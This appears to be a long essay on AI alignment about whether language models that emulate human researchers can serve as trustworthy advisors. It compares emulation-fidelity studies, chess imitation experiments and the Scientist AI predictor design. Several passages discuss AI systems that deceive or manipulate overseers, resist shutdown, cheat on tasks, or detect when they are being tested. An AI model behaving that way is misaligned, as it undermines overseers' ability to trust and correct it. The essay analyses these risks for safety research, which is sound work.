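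One reader replied that instinct guards against the dangers of reflection, since someone reasoning from a grand theory may conclude that mass killing is right even though it feels wrong. Dai answered that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience, and later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other.

An emulated researcher would face several unfamiliar conditions at once. The team's question may concern a kind of AI that nobody has built, and she would have to answer it without talking to colleagues or getting a night's sleep. These conditions matter even if the language model doesn't feel lonely, because it predicts what she would write in the circumstances the prompt describes. If she learns from the prompt that she is a copy, an accurate prediction includes any effect that news would have on her judgement.

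The copy would also be easier to manipulate than the real researcher. The researcher would notice if an inventor sent her a tenth version of the same proposal, but a copy that forgets each version would let him try as many times as he likes. People would have more reason to attempt this as the field came to rely more on the copy's verdicts.

Dai suggested relying on idealised people, such as brain emulations living together in a safe and familiar virtual world. That takes too much computing power, so he proposed an AI whose ultimate goal refers to these idealised people but which learns from real ones in the meantime. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that he would often trust the people in a situation over people reasoning about it from far away. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah accepted this.

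The team can address much of the problem by improving the copy's setting, without giving up on human copies. It can describe an ordinary working week in the prompt, include comments from colleagues, and restrict who may consult the copy and how often. It can do less about the question itself. If nobody has relevant experience, choosing a better person to copy won't help much. But the real researcher would be just as inexperienced, so this is a reason to doubt any human's answer, whether or not it comes from a copy.

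### Why a model of people is harder to audit

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI raised a different concern in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people evaluate things in practice, such as whether a plan looks good to them after an hour. A system that models humans learns how people evaluate things in practice, and its designers hope this will serve what people would want on reflection.

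Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a powerful AI designing the transit system for a new city. Its operators run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the plans look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that how reassuring this should be depends on whether the system models people. If it has learned what humans approve of, its plans may look good for that reason alone.

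Suppose, for illustration, that half of the possible plans are good and that every good plan looks good to the auditors. If the system knows nothing about people, perhaps 10% of the bad plans also look good. A plan that passes the audit is then good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system knows enough about people to make 60% of the bad plans look good, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%, even though the plan looks good to the auditors in both cases.

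Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests instead of the material. Her score is then a worse measure of what she knows.

The argument applies most strongly to a system that searches for plans people will approve, and less to an emulated researcher, even though the emulation consists entirely of a human model. Training rewards an imitator for matching what the researcher wrote, whether or not anyone liked it, so an accurate copy would write a misleading review only if she would. The team could still bring the problem back by rewording the prompt until the review looks right. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a similar effect when people keep rejecting and debugging a system, though they consider this pressure weaker than that of a search inside the system.

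Any emulation of a human is likely to share some blind spots with its human reviewers, so they are likely to miss some of its mistakes. A proof checker would give a more independent second opinion than another person or another emulation.

Knowledge of people also makes other failures worse. If a programming error reverses a system's objective, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective be about puzzles than human preferences. They also think a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. If an emulation is enough like a person to have experiences, running a hundred copies for an afternoon and then deleting them might itself be wrong. Copying a kinder researcher wouldn't remove these dangers, because they depend on how much the system has learned about humans.

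In a 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant gave a reason he had come to consider stronger. Overseers might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had no hope that they could tell honest thinking about people from thinking about how to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of humans would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He agreed that a system limited to science would be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than humans, but he was more afraid of it once it was much smarter, when it could learn about people quickly and for its own purposes.

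Both thought the plan unlikely to work. Kumar and Garrabrant had already listed its difficulties in 2019. It is hard to tell a system what to do if it has no model of people, since even a transit plan depends on many assumptions about passengers. An alignment advisor without such a model has the same trouble. It could check a proof, but it could hardly predict whether human raters will notice when an AI lies to them.

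### What imitation brings with it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that an AI trained on human text can pick up human motives. People want to stay alive and to gain influence, and they sometimes deceive others to get what they want. Some of the characters a language model can imitate might lie to their operators or try to escape if put in an AI's position. Developers can't anticipate every context, so they can't be sure which of these characters the model will imitate.

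The same paper accepts that a model trained only to match human text has no goal of its own. The danger comes from the characters the model writes, especially when other software carries out their decisions. Cohen coauthored the paper, but he and Hutter also argue that imitators very likely won't cause extinction. These positions are compatible because an advisor could be untrustworthy in many ways without causing extinction.

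For the team, this argument is largely about which person and situation to choose. The researcher has little reason to protect herself if the prompt describes her reviewing a colleague's proof, but she has a strong reason if she learns from the prompt that the team will delete her if she approves the method.

People also say things they don't believe and believe things that are false, so no choice of person to emulate can remove the gap between what someone would say and what is true. A prompt that asks for true statements doesn't close that gap, and neither does one that calls a review correct. A faithful emulation also copies the ways people misstate or misjudge their confidence. A football pundit may hedge to protect his reputation, while someone who knows nothing about the game feels certain that the team with the star player will win.

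This last objection applies to every human copy, so the team should treat the emulated review as an expert's testimony, which can still be useful but can be wrong for all the usual reasons.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and his coauthors propose a system called Scientist AI that explains what people say instead of continuing it. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics in more detail. Many of these researchers work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

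The design first changes the training data. If an article claims that a training method works, the system records "this author, writing on this date, claimed that the method works". It reserves plain statements of fact for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses. "The method works" becomes a hidden variable, a statement whose truth the system has to infer. In training, the system must consider that the author may have made the claim because the method works, or for another reason, such as selling the method or repeating a rumour.

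Suppose half of an inventor's proposed methods are flawed, and the researcher has a grudge against him. She calls his flawed methods flawed 90% of the time, and his sound ones flawed 60% of the time. A perfect emulation of her will call his next method flawed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75%. The Scientist AI would treat her verdict as evidence. If she calls the method flawed, the probability that it is flawed is (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.75, or 60%, only a little above the initial 50%.

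The 2026 design calls the part that gives probabilities the Predictor. For a question y in a context x, it outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that a perfect reasoner would give after starting from a chosen set of prior beliefs and updating on all the data. For harder questions, a second part called the Explainer proposes statements that might matter. Suppose it proposes "the third step of the proof holds for models of every size". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.4, and gives the method a 0.7 chance of working if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, the answer is

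0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31.

The system can return the statement with the number, so the team can see what the answer depends on and ask about the third step next. The team would not get a review in the researcher's style. They could also ask how likely she is to condemn the method, and that answer might be very different from 0.31.

The other main feature is consequence invariance, a term from Bengio and colleagues. Developers never reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. The Predictor can forecast that a warning would cause a panic, but its training doesn't favour warnings that cause or prevent panics. If the system has to act, separate code that people can inspect selects the action. Before releasing an answer, this code queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving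 no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

### How far the 2026 safety case reaches

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

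probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C could be a trillion, the bound would be 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

Nobody has measured either quantity, so the case depends on arguments that both are small. A serious plot would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If it took 40 independent errors, and a random Predictor had a 10% chance of making each one, the probability of making all 40 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But the errors would not be independent if a single hidden goal produced them all. Bengio and colleagues answer that Predictors with such a pattern are still rare at every level of training performance, and that training provides no signal leading towards them. They treat the second claim as plausible and list it among the conditions of the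 theorem.

The theorem concerns only coordinated harm from a Predictor's hidden aims. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A single wrong verdict on a training method would be such a mistake, and this is the failure that matters most to the team. The case also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agents built on top of the Predictor. A user could create such an agent by repeatedly asking what a goal-seeking agent would do next and then doing it.

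Accuracy is also a problem. The paper specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all text consists of people's claims, so the system would have to learn what "is true" means in fields where it has seen few established facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that a shared fact will usually explain many people's claims better than separate stories about each person, and they say this needs empirical testing. Alignment is one of the harder fields for this assumption, since researchers there often share a belief because they have read the same essays.

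Moral questions are harder still. Whether a method is safe enough to use depends partly on which risks are acceptable. The system can record that somebody called a risk acceptable, but Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it will converge on the moral truth. The emulated researcher would at least give her own judgement, and the team could challenge that judgement.

The design also faces the earlier objections about human models. The system has to understand grudges to discount them, and it has to model lying and strategy to predict agents. If a fault ever gave it a goal, it would know a great deal about how to mislead people. The proposed protection depends on the system having no motive to mislead. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind the case for the design. Until there are results, the predictor's main advantages over a human emulation, whose flaws people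 partly know, remain theoretical.

### Whether familiar motives are safer

Defenders of human copies can reply, as Conjecture does, that people have long experience of human flaws. A team that consults an expert asks who pays her, whether she dislikes the inventor, and what a second expert thinks. If the emulation is accurate, these checks still work, and the team can also show an odd verdict to the researcher it copies and ask whether she would stand by it. An unfamiliar reasoner might fail in ways these checks would miss.

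The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains an argument that would make human-likeness much more important. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, examined it in a December 2025 talk. In his reconstruction, current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, the world such an AI would like best is one humans find worthless, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

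Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs would have strange drives, but he isn't convinced that this would lead to catastrophe. Image classifiers can mistake a doctored photograph of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, yet they still work decently on most new pictures. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that an AI will behave strangely in the situations that matter, and in a way that leads to a seizure of power. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, which doesn't require them to share human values perfectly. In his view, the demand for perfect values comes from imagining an all-powerful dictator, a role he wouldn't trust a human with either.

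He also thinks AIs may be more human-like than the argument assumes. Evolution shaped animals that had no concept of genetic fitness and so could not aim at it, whereas language models learn human concepts such as honesty from an enormous amount of human writing, and training can build on those concepts. However, he also quotes an AI's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which repeatedly used phrases like "they parted illusions" and is hard to read as the thinking of a familiar sort of person.

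Human-likeness could also be a disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that people generally don't let others shut them down, and dislike brainwashing. Developers want to switch an AI off, retrain it, and test it in ways that would be wrong to test a person. A system that reacts as a human would might resent or resist this treatment. People have little experience of how humans behave when treated this way, so familiarity with human motives is less help in predicting what the system would do. An oracle that predicts what a researcher at her desk would say avoids much of this problem, as long as nothing in its context raises the subject of what will happen to the oracle itself.

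Human ethics may still offer a useful kind of rule. An honest person refuses to lie, even if one lie now would prevent five later, because her rule is about her own actions and not the total number of lies in the world. Carlsmith hopes AIs can refuse to resist shutdown in the same way, since such a rule gives a clever planner less reason to do something drastic to uphold it. He thinks small differences in the rule may be harmless, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be safe to deal with.

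His standard for an alignment assistant is that it should do the research better than humans and be at least as trustworthy as they are. Neither design has met it. The team can compare an emulated review with a real one once the researcher has an afternoon to write it, but this shows only that the copy resembles her. To check whether about 30% of the claims to which the Scientist AI gave a probability of 0.3 were true, they need many questions whose answers have become known, and few claims about aligning very powerful AI have been settled.

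Carlsmith also recommends getting to know a system at a fixed level of ability before giving it more responsibility. He compares this to studying a brain emulation, whose operators can learn a lot about the emulated person if they don't give him an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day they put him in charge of something important. The comparison assumes that the emulated person behaves the same way in tests and on the job. In a LawZero experiment, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, and could often locate the disturbance perfectly. Some training methods disturb a model in a recognisable way, so developers of any kind of reasoner may have to check that it can't tell training from use.

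## How closely imitators match people, and when they exceed them

People's long experience of human flaws helps them judge a copy only if the copy resembles a human. Researchers have mostly tested this resemblance with surveys and psychology experiments, because it is easy to compare a person's multiple-choice answers with her copy's. An alignment review is much harder to score. No study here asked a model to reproduce a week of expert thought, which is probably harder to copy than a survey answer.

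### A thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans who roughly represented the country's adults. Each participant spent two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views, which produced 6,491 words per person on average. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Participants and simulations then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' backgrounds, behaviour and beliefs.

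The simulations chose the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time, compared with about 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives about 0.85, so the study is often cited as showing that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. That seems less impressive given that a simulation with only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

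Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding participants' answers to other survey questions to the prompt. In a comparison of 200 participants, simulations based on demographics matched 61% of a person's answers, and simulations based on the interview and survey matched 73%. Participants matched 80% of their own earlier answers. The extra information closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations and the participants' own consistency.

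They also checked whether the simulations matched the individual participants more closely than the model's default answers, which it gives when it has no information about a participant. The demographic simulations agreed with the default more often than with the person (75% against 61%). When the prompt included the interview and survey, the simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the default 64%.

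Some of this success came from looking up answers in the interviews, which stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after the researchers had removed duplicated questions. For about four in ten, the interviews contained information the model could reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The extra information did not help with decisions about money. In five economic games, participants chose how much to share with others or contribute to a common pool, with real payments at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Demographic simulations missed by 0.27, and predicting the sample average for everyone would have missed by 0.28. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by only 0.21. Park and colleagues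 suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. The alignment researcher's published reviews may have the same gap, showing how she argues but perhaps not what she would conclude if a friend's funding depended on her verdict.

### Matching a population and matching a person

A model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still predict individuals no better than chance. Suppose 50 out of 100 people support a policy. A model that answers "yes" for 50 of them at random gets the total right, but it matches each person only half the time. A model can also be right about most individuals and wrong about the total. If 70 out of 100 people say yes, a model that answers "yes" for all of them is right about 70 people but overestimates support by 30 percentage points.

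Recent systems do well at the population task. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts what share of a group of Europeans will choose each answer to a survey question. The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to be exact. If 60% of a group say yes and the model predicts 55%, the error is 0.05. On questions left out of training but taken from the same families of surveys, the model's average error was 0.0449, compared with 0.0509 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.0556 for assuming that each group answered like the whole country.

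In the same work, special training brought the small model level with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading general model, but only on the kind of opinion survey it had trained on. Its error on those surveys was 0.0608, against 0.0607 for Claude. On new questions, its error was 0.0468 and Claude's was 0.0331.

This system has no interviews or individual records, so it cannot imitate a particular person. A system like it could estimate what share of alignment researchers would reject the team's method. That might be useful, but the team wanted the judgement of one person who is unusually good at finding flaws, and even an accurate estimate for the whole field would mostly reflect the views of people less skilled at this.

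Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. In the revised thousand-person study, the answers of simulations based on demographics varied only 70% as much as the participants' answers. Using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. A panel of simulated reviewers would appear to agree more than the real reviewers do, and the team could mistake this agreement for confidence.

### New questions

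Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with a group of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and many other topics. Each person's "digital twin" was a language model, GPT-4.1, with all those answers in its prompt. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants, measuring 164 outcomes in total, including how willing people were to share a news article and what they thought of hiring by algorithm.

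| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If she answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins differ from each other in the way the people do. Suppose one person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and another at 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off. So are twins that answer 3 and 5, but their answers correctly show which person feels less in control.

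Giving the model more than 500 answers about a person improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no personal information. The improvement over giving it 14 demographic facts was too small to be statistically significant. The twins got somewhat better at telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak, about the same as between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated.

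That last result is the opposite of what Park and colleagues found in 2026. Better models may be part of the reason, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results than with GPT-4.1. The difference in questions probably matters more. A long interview about someone's life is more relevant to a survey of her circumstances and attitudes than to a newly invented experiment about luxury goods or storytelling.

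People tend to stay with whichever option someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. In the digital-twin study, the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment, but none in a new experiment on the same tendency. Peng and colleagues think the twins probably did well on the classic version because descriptions of it were in the model's training data.

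The team could easily make this mistake by testing their emulation on methods the researcher has reviewed in public, since those reviews may be in the model's training data. A fair test would use reviews that she wrote after the training data ended or never published. It should also include her answers to the same questions some weeks apart, because her own consistency limits how closely the emulation can be expected to match her.

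### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model, Centaur, directly on people's behaviour instead of describing a person in a prompt (*Centaur*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Centaur is Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). It predicts the choices of participants in the test data well, and its internal activity came to correspond more closely to human behaviour during training. Binz and colleagues therefore consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people think across many tasks.

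*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the last step, arguing that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition because it proposes no mechanism by which people make choices. Centaur would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that did not come from humans.

An advisor's users should care a bit more about how a model reaches its answers than someone who only wants predictions, because they want answers to questions unlike the ones in the training data. If a model reaches a person's answers by a different route, its answers may differ from the person's once the question changes. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT. This is weak evidence against Centaur, since they note that the underlying Llama model, the format of their questions or the unfamiliar tasks could each explain the result.

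### Why prediction may take more than human ability

So far, imitators have mostly fallen short of the people they copy. Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text can also push a model beyond human ability. He was responding to the common argument that a model trained to imitate human writing won't develop abilities humans lack, because it has no use for them.

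One of his arguments is that text records only part of what produced it. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the laboratory, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of chemistry or biology as well as of how scientists write. A news report depends on events that perhaps nobody foresaw. People may also spend days writing a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed and fairly small amount of computation for each word. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described learning to predict text as learning to predict the processes that produced it, and compared the text to a shadow of those processes.

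He also argues that predicting someone perfectly can take more ability than being that person. Anyone can pick the primes 101 and 103, multiply them and write down "10,403 = 101 × 103". A model that has seen only "10,403 =" must find the factors itself to be sure of what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, a person with a computer can still write the line easily, but no known method can predict it.

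Human mistakes are another example. Suppose the researcher works out 17 × 24 by hand, forgets to carry a 1, and writes 308 instead of 408. Carelessness was enough for her to make this mistake, but to predict it, a model would need to represent how the multiplication works, which step she tends to skip, and what answer results when she skips it.

Both arguments are about what the training rewards, not what any actual model will achieve. The penalty for a poor prediction keeps falling as a model improves, and nothing special happens to it at human level. In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, several readers accepted this but disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, a task that nobody can ever finish either. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the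 idea that imitation training stops at the level of the text. Another reader saw no reason to think that existing designs would ever predict well enough for the argument to matter.

Another objection in the same discussion, which a commenter credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that a model can predict the next word well and still write a bad long document. Each word the model adds takes the text slightly further from anything a human wrote. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, it continues as though it had been, and the analysis soon makes no sense. The same could happen to a three-page review with a mistake on its first page. Others replied that people also make such mistakes and fix them as they go, and that a model might too.

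### A hidden ability need not appear in the answers

Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the same mistakes. She may be far cleverer than her character, but the audience can't see that while she stays in the role.

Defenders of imitation can therefore reply that if the researcher would write 308, then 408 is a prediction error, even if the model could easily have worked out the right answer. One commenter argued about the worst case, much as Cohen and Hutter did, that text which took over the world would also be a prediction error. On this view, an accurate model of the researcher answers at her level even if it is capable of more. The reply assumes that training produced a model that does predict, and that the prompt makes a human the most likely author. The second assumption becomes doubtful as requests approach the "max human" limit.

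Digital twins show that current systems often exceed the people they imitate. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins tended to know the answers to questions with objectively correct answers, even though the people they were imitating often did not. They also reasoned better about numbers. Adding an irrelevant third option to a choice often changes what people pick, but it did not affect the twins in the same way. Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which simulations distort human behaviour. Interviews and surveys reduced seven of them by about half, but did not reduce the eighth, this excess of rationality.

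The models in these studies had gone through reward training, which usually favours correct answers, so the results may not come from imitation alone. Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own responses. This reduced most of the other distortions further but introduced a new one in the economic games, where the model portrayed people as too generous.

If the emulation knows more than the researcher, some of its review would be her judgement and some would come from the model, and nobody could tell which was which, though the team might be pleased with the extra knowledge. They can test for this by asking the emulation questions that she once got wrong and whose answers have since become clear. If it gets many of them right, it isn't giving her answers.

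### Chess players and their imitators

Chess is a good place to test the limits of imitation, because websites hold enormous numbers of human games and ratings measure skill fairly precisely. Maia is a family of chess models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained to predict human moves. Each model learned from about 10 million online games between players in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1199.

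The Maia models match the move a player actually made a little over half the time. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the weakest models seem to play better than the people they imitate, as long as they stick closely to the most likely moves. The strongest model is hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it learned from, who were rated 1900 to 1999. It keeps up with them only in very fast games, where people must rely on intuition.

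This suggests that imitation copies quick judgement better than it copies planning. Jacob and colleagues tested the idea by adding some planning to the models. Before each move, the program explored 50 lines of play, guided by Maia's prediction of the human move and an estimate of who was winning. In effect, the program maximised its expected result minus an adjustable penalty for departing from Maia's prediction, expressed as a KL divergence. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each version predicted.

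| Players' ratings | Imitation alone | Best setting with planning | Weakest pull towards human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Some planning made the models play more like humans, and it helped most in imitating the strongest players, who presumably plan the most. It also made the models much stronger. In both chess and Go, most settings improved both strength and human likeness, and some versions beat plain imitation in more than 90% of games while still predicting human moves better. When the pull towards human play was too weak, however, the program played less like a human than plain imitation did.

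An emulated researcher may behave similarly. A model that writes her verdict without reasoning first will probably match her first impression better than the conclusion she would reach after a week. Letting it reason at length could bring it closer to her, but beyond some point it would produce its own answers instead of hers. The chess researchers could find the best setting because they had huge numbers of human moves to compare with, while the team has only a small collection of reviews.

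### How a vote can beat the voters

The weaker Maia models outplay their teachers because many people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 11 advisors answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, adding up the terms from k = 6 to k = 11,

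where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisors out of 11. So the group is right about 75% of the time although no member does better than 60%. With 101 such advisors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

A language model can reproduce the result of this vote without a meeting. If 60% of the people in its training data answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no", it learns roughly those probabilities. Its operator can then adjust the "temperature", T, which usually means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 turns 60% and 40% into about 69% and 31%. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer, which is the majority's choice.

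*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess models that learned only by predicting the next character in written records of games. The models were not shown a board or told the rules. The researchers drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and gave each model only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish at three of its levels.

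When the temperature was close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

A proof in the same paper explains why the low temperature matters. If every teacher is equally likely to have answered any given question, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 reproduces the average of its teachers' behaviour, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. Choosing the most common move can lift the score above that limit, because it discards the occasional blunders. A weak player often plays sensibly for many moves and then makes a terrible one, and different players blunder in different positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by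 about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

Stronger players make fewer such mistakes, and their moves in a given position vary less. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that higher-rated groups played less varied games, and think this is why the third model did not improve on its teachers. They write that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but one rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Maia's results also fit this pattern, since its weakest models gained most from averaging.

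The same paper proves that a model can outperform even a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random. An emulation of the team's researcher, run at low temperature, could therefore avoid the slips she makes when she is tired. It would then be better than she is on an average day, but no better than she is at her most careful. This exceeds the human-level ceiling only mildly, and the team can check it, since she would presumably accept the corrections if they showed them to her.

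### When averaging fails

The gain disappears if everybody makes the same mistakes. If all 11 advisors learned the subject from the same textbook and always agree, their majority is right 60% of the time, just as each of them is. Sharing only some mistakes still limits the gain. Suppose every advisor gets the same 30% of questions wrong, and on the other 70% each is independently right six times out of seven. Each advisor is still right 60% of the time overall. Their majority is right about 70% of the time, and adding a thousand more advisors would not raise this above 70%, because they would all get the same 30% wrong.

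Voting can also make answers less accurate. On questions where each advisor is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time. New questions in alignment could well be like this. If one expert in five notices the flaw that ruins a training method, the most common review omits it, and a model at low temperature will write that review every time. The team would do better to draw 20 reviews at an ordinary temperature and read the unusual ones carefully, although they would then have to work out which were insights and which were blunders.

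### Pooling what different people know

A model can still learn useful things from people who share a misconception if they mostly write about other subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. It can average out their errors, follow a different source on each subject, or combine facts that no single source put together.

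To study these separately, the researchers invented a world of people, places and organisations, so that no model could have read about it. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained language models on the paragraphs. A model got a question right if it completed a sentence with the true fact.

In the averaging experiment, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, even when each expert had only 20% of the facts right. The experts' errors were independent and spread over many different answers, so the correct answer was usually the most common one.

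Next, the researchers gave each expert a few subjects to know well, and varied how far the experts kept to those subjects when they wrote. With enough experts who did so, the models came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. A theorem for two experts, a and b, states what this requires. If r is how well an expert answers a question and g is the chance that a text on that question comes from that expert, the model can beat both of them only if

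E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0,

which means that the expert who is better on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it. This is a reasonable description of medicine or law, where specialists write most of the specialist literature. It is less clearly true of alignment, where anybody can post an opinion on any proposal, and the people who build the largest systems may publish little about them.

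Combining facts was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Mara works for a company called Tolven, and another knows that Tolven's head office is in Brask. Neither expert can say which city Mara's employer is based in, but someone who knew both facts could. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combinations that some single expert did know. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could answer. A shortcut based on which words often appear together would have scored 20%. Rewording the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, which in this example is the company's name, it scored over 60%.

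These experiments show clearly how pooling works, but only for short facts in an artificial world. Combining two halves of an address is very different from combining a statistician's objection with an engineer's into a new argument against a training method. Abreu and colleagues also point out that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, their term for a model finding an ability that none of its sources had.

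### Which limits imitation has passed

The phrase "better than humans" can therefore mean three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Achievement | What it takes | Evidence from imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outplaying one's own teachers | Mistakes that differ from person to person | Good in chess, for teachers of modest skill |
| Knowing more than any one person | Specialists who write about their own subjects | Good for invented facts, weaker for combining them |
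| Outperforming every human | New abilities, or planning beyond anyone's | None in these experiments |

The chess models that surpassed the players they were trained on reached a rating of about 1500, which many people exceed. Maia's builders easily found 10 million games by players rated in the 1900s. Jacob and colleagues report that in Go, pure imitators trained on top players' games did no better than mid-ranked experts on public servers. The programs that defeat every human at these games reached that level by playing against themselves and learning from the results. The superhuman results of today's language models likewise come from systems trained with rewards. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiment shows only the removal of errors, so it offers no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond human experts.

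This doesn't prove that a ceiling exists. The models in the experiments were small (50 million parameters in *Transcendence*), and Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to very good predictors of very varied text. The decisive test would be to train a huge model only on human writing and see whether it could do something no person can, but that would be hard to do. One reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong remarked that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers were already adding reward training and machine-written data.

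For an advisor, knowing more than any one person may matter sooner than outperforming everyone. A model that has learned from thousands of specialists could write a review that draws on statistics, cryptography and the history of a particular program. A group of people could have written the same review, but the researcher named in the prompt could not have written or checked all of it alone. A team using the model would need a specialist to check each part and someone to judge whether the parts fit together.

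## Whether an imitator could have aims of its own

An imitator that knows more than the researcher may still do nothing except imitate her. The imitator would be much more dangerous if some part of it used that knowledge for a purpose she doesn't share.

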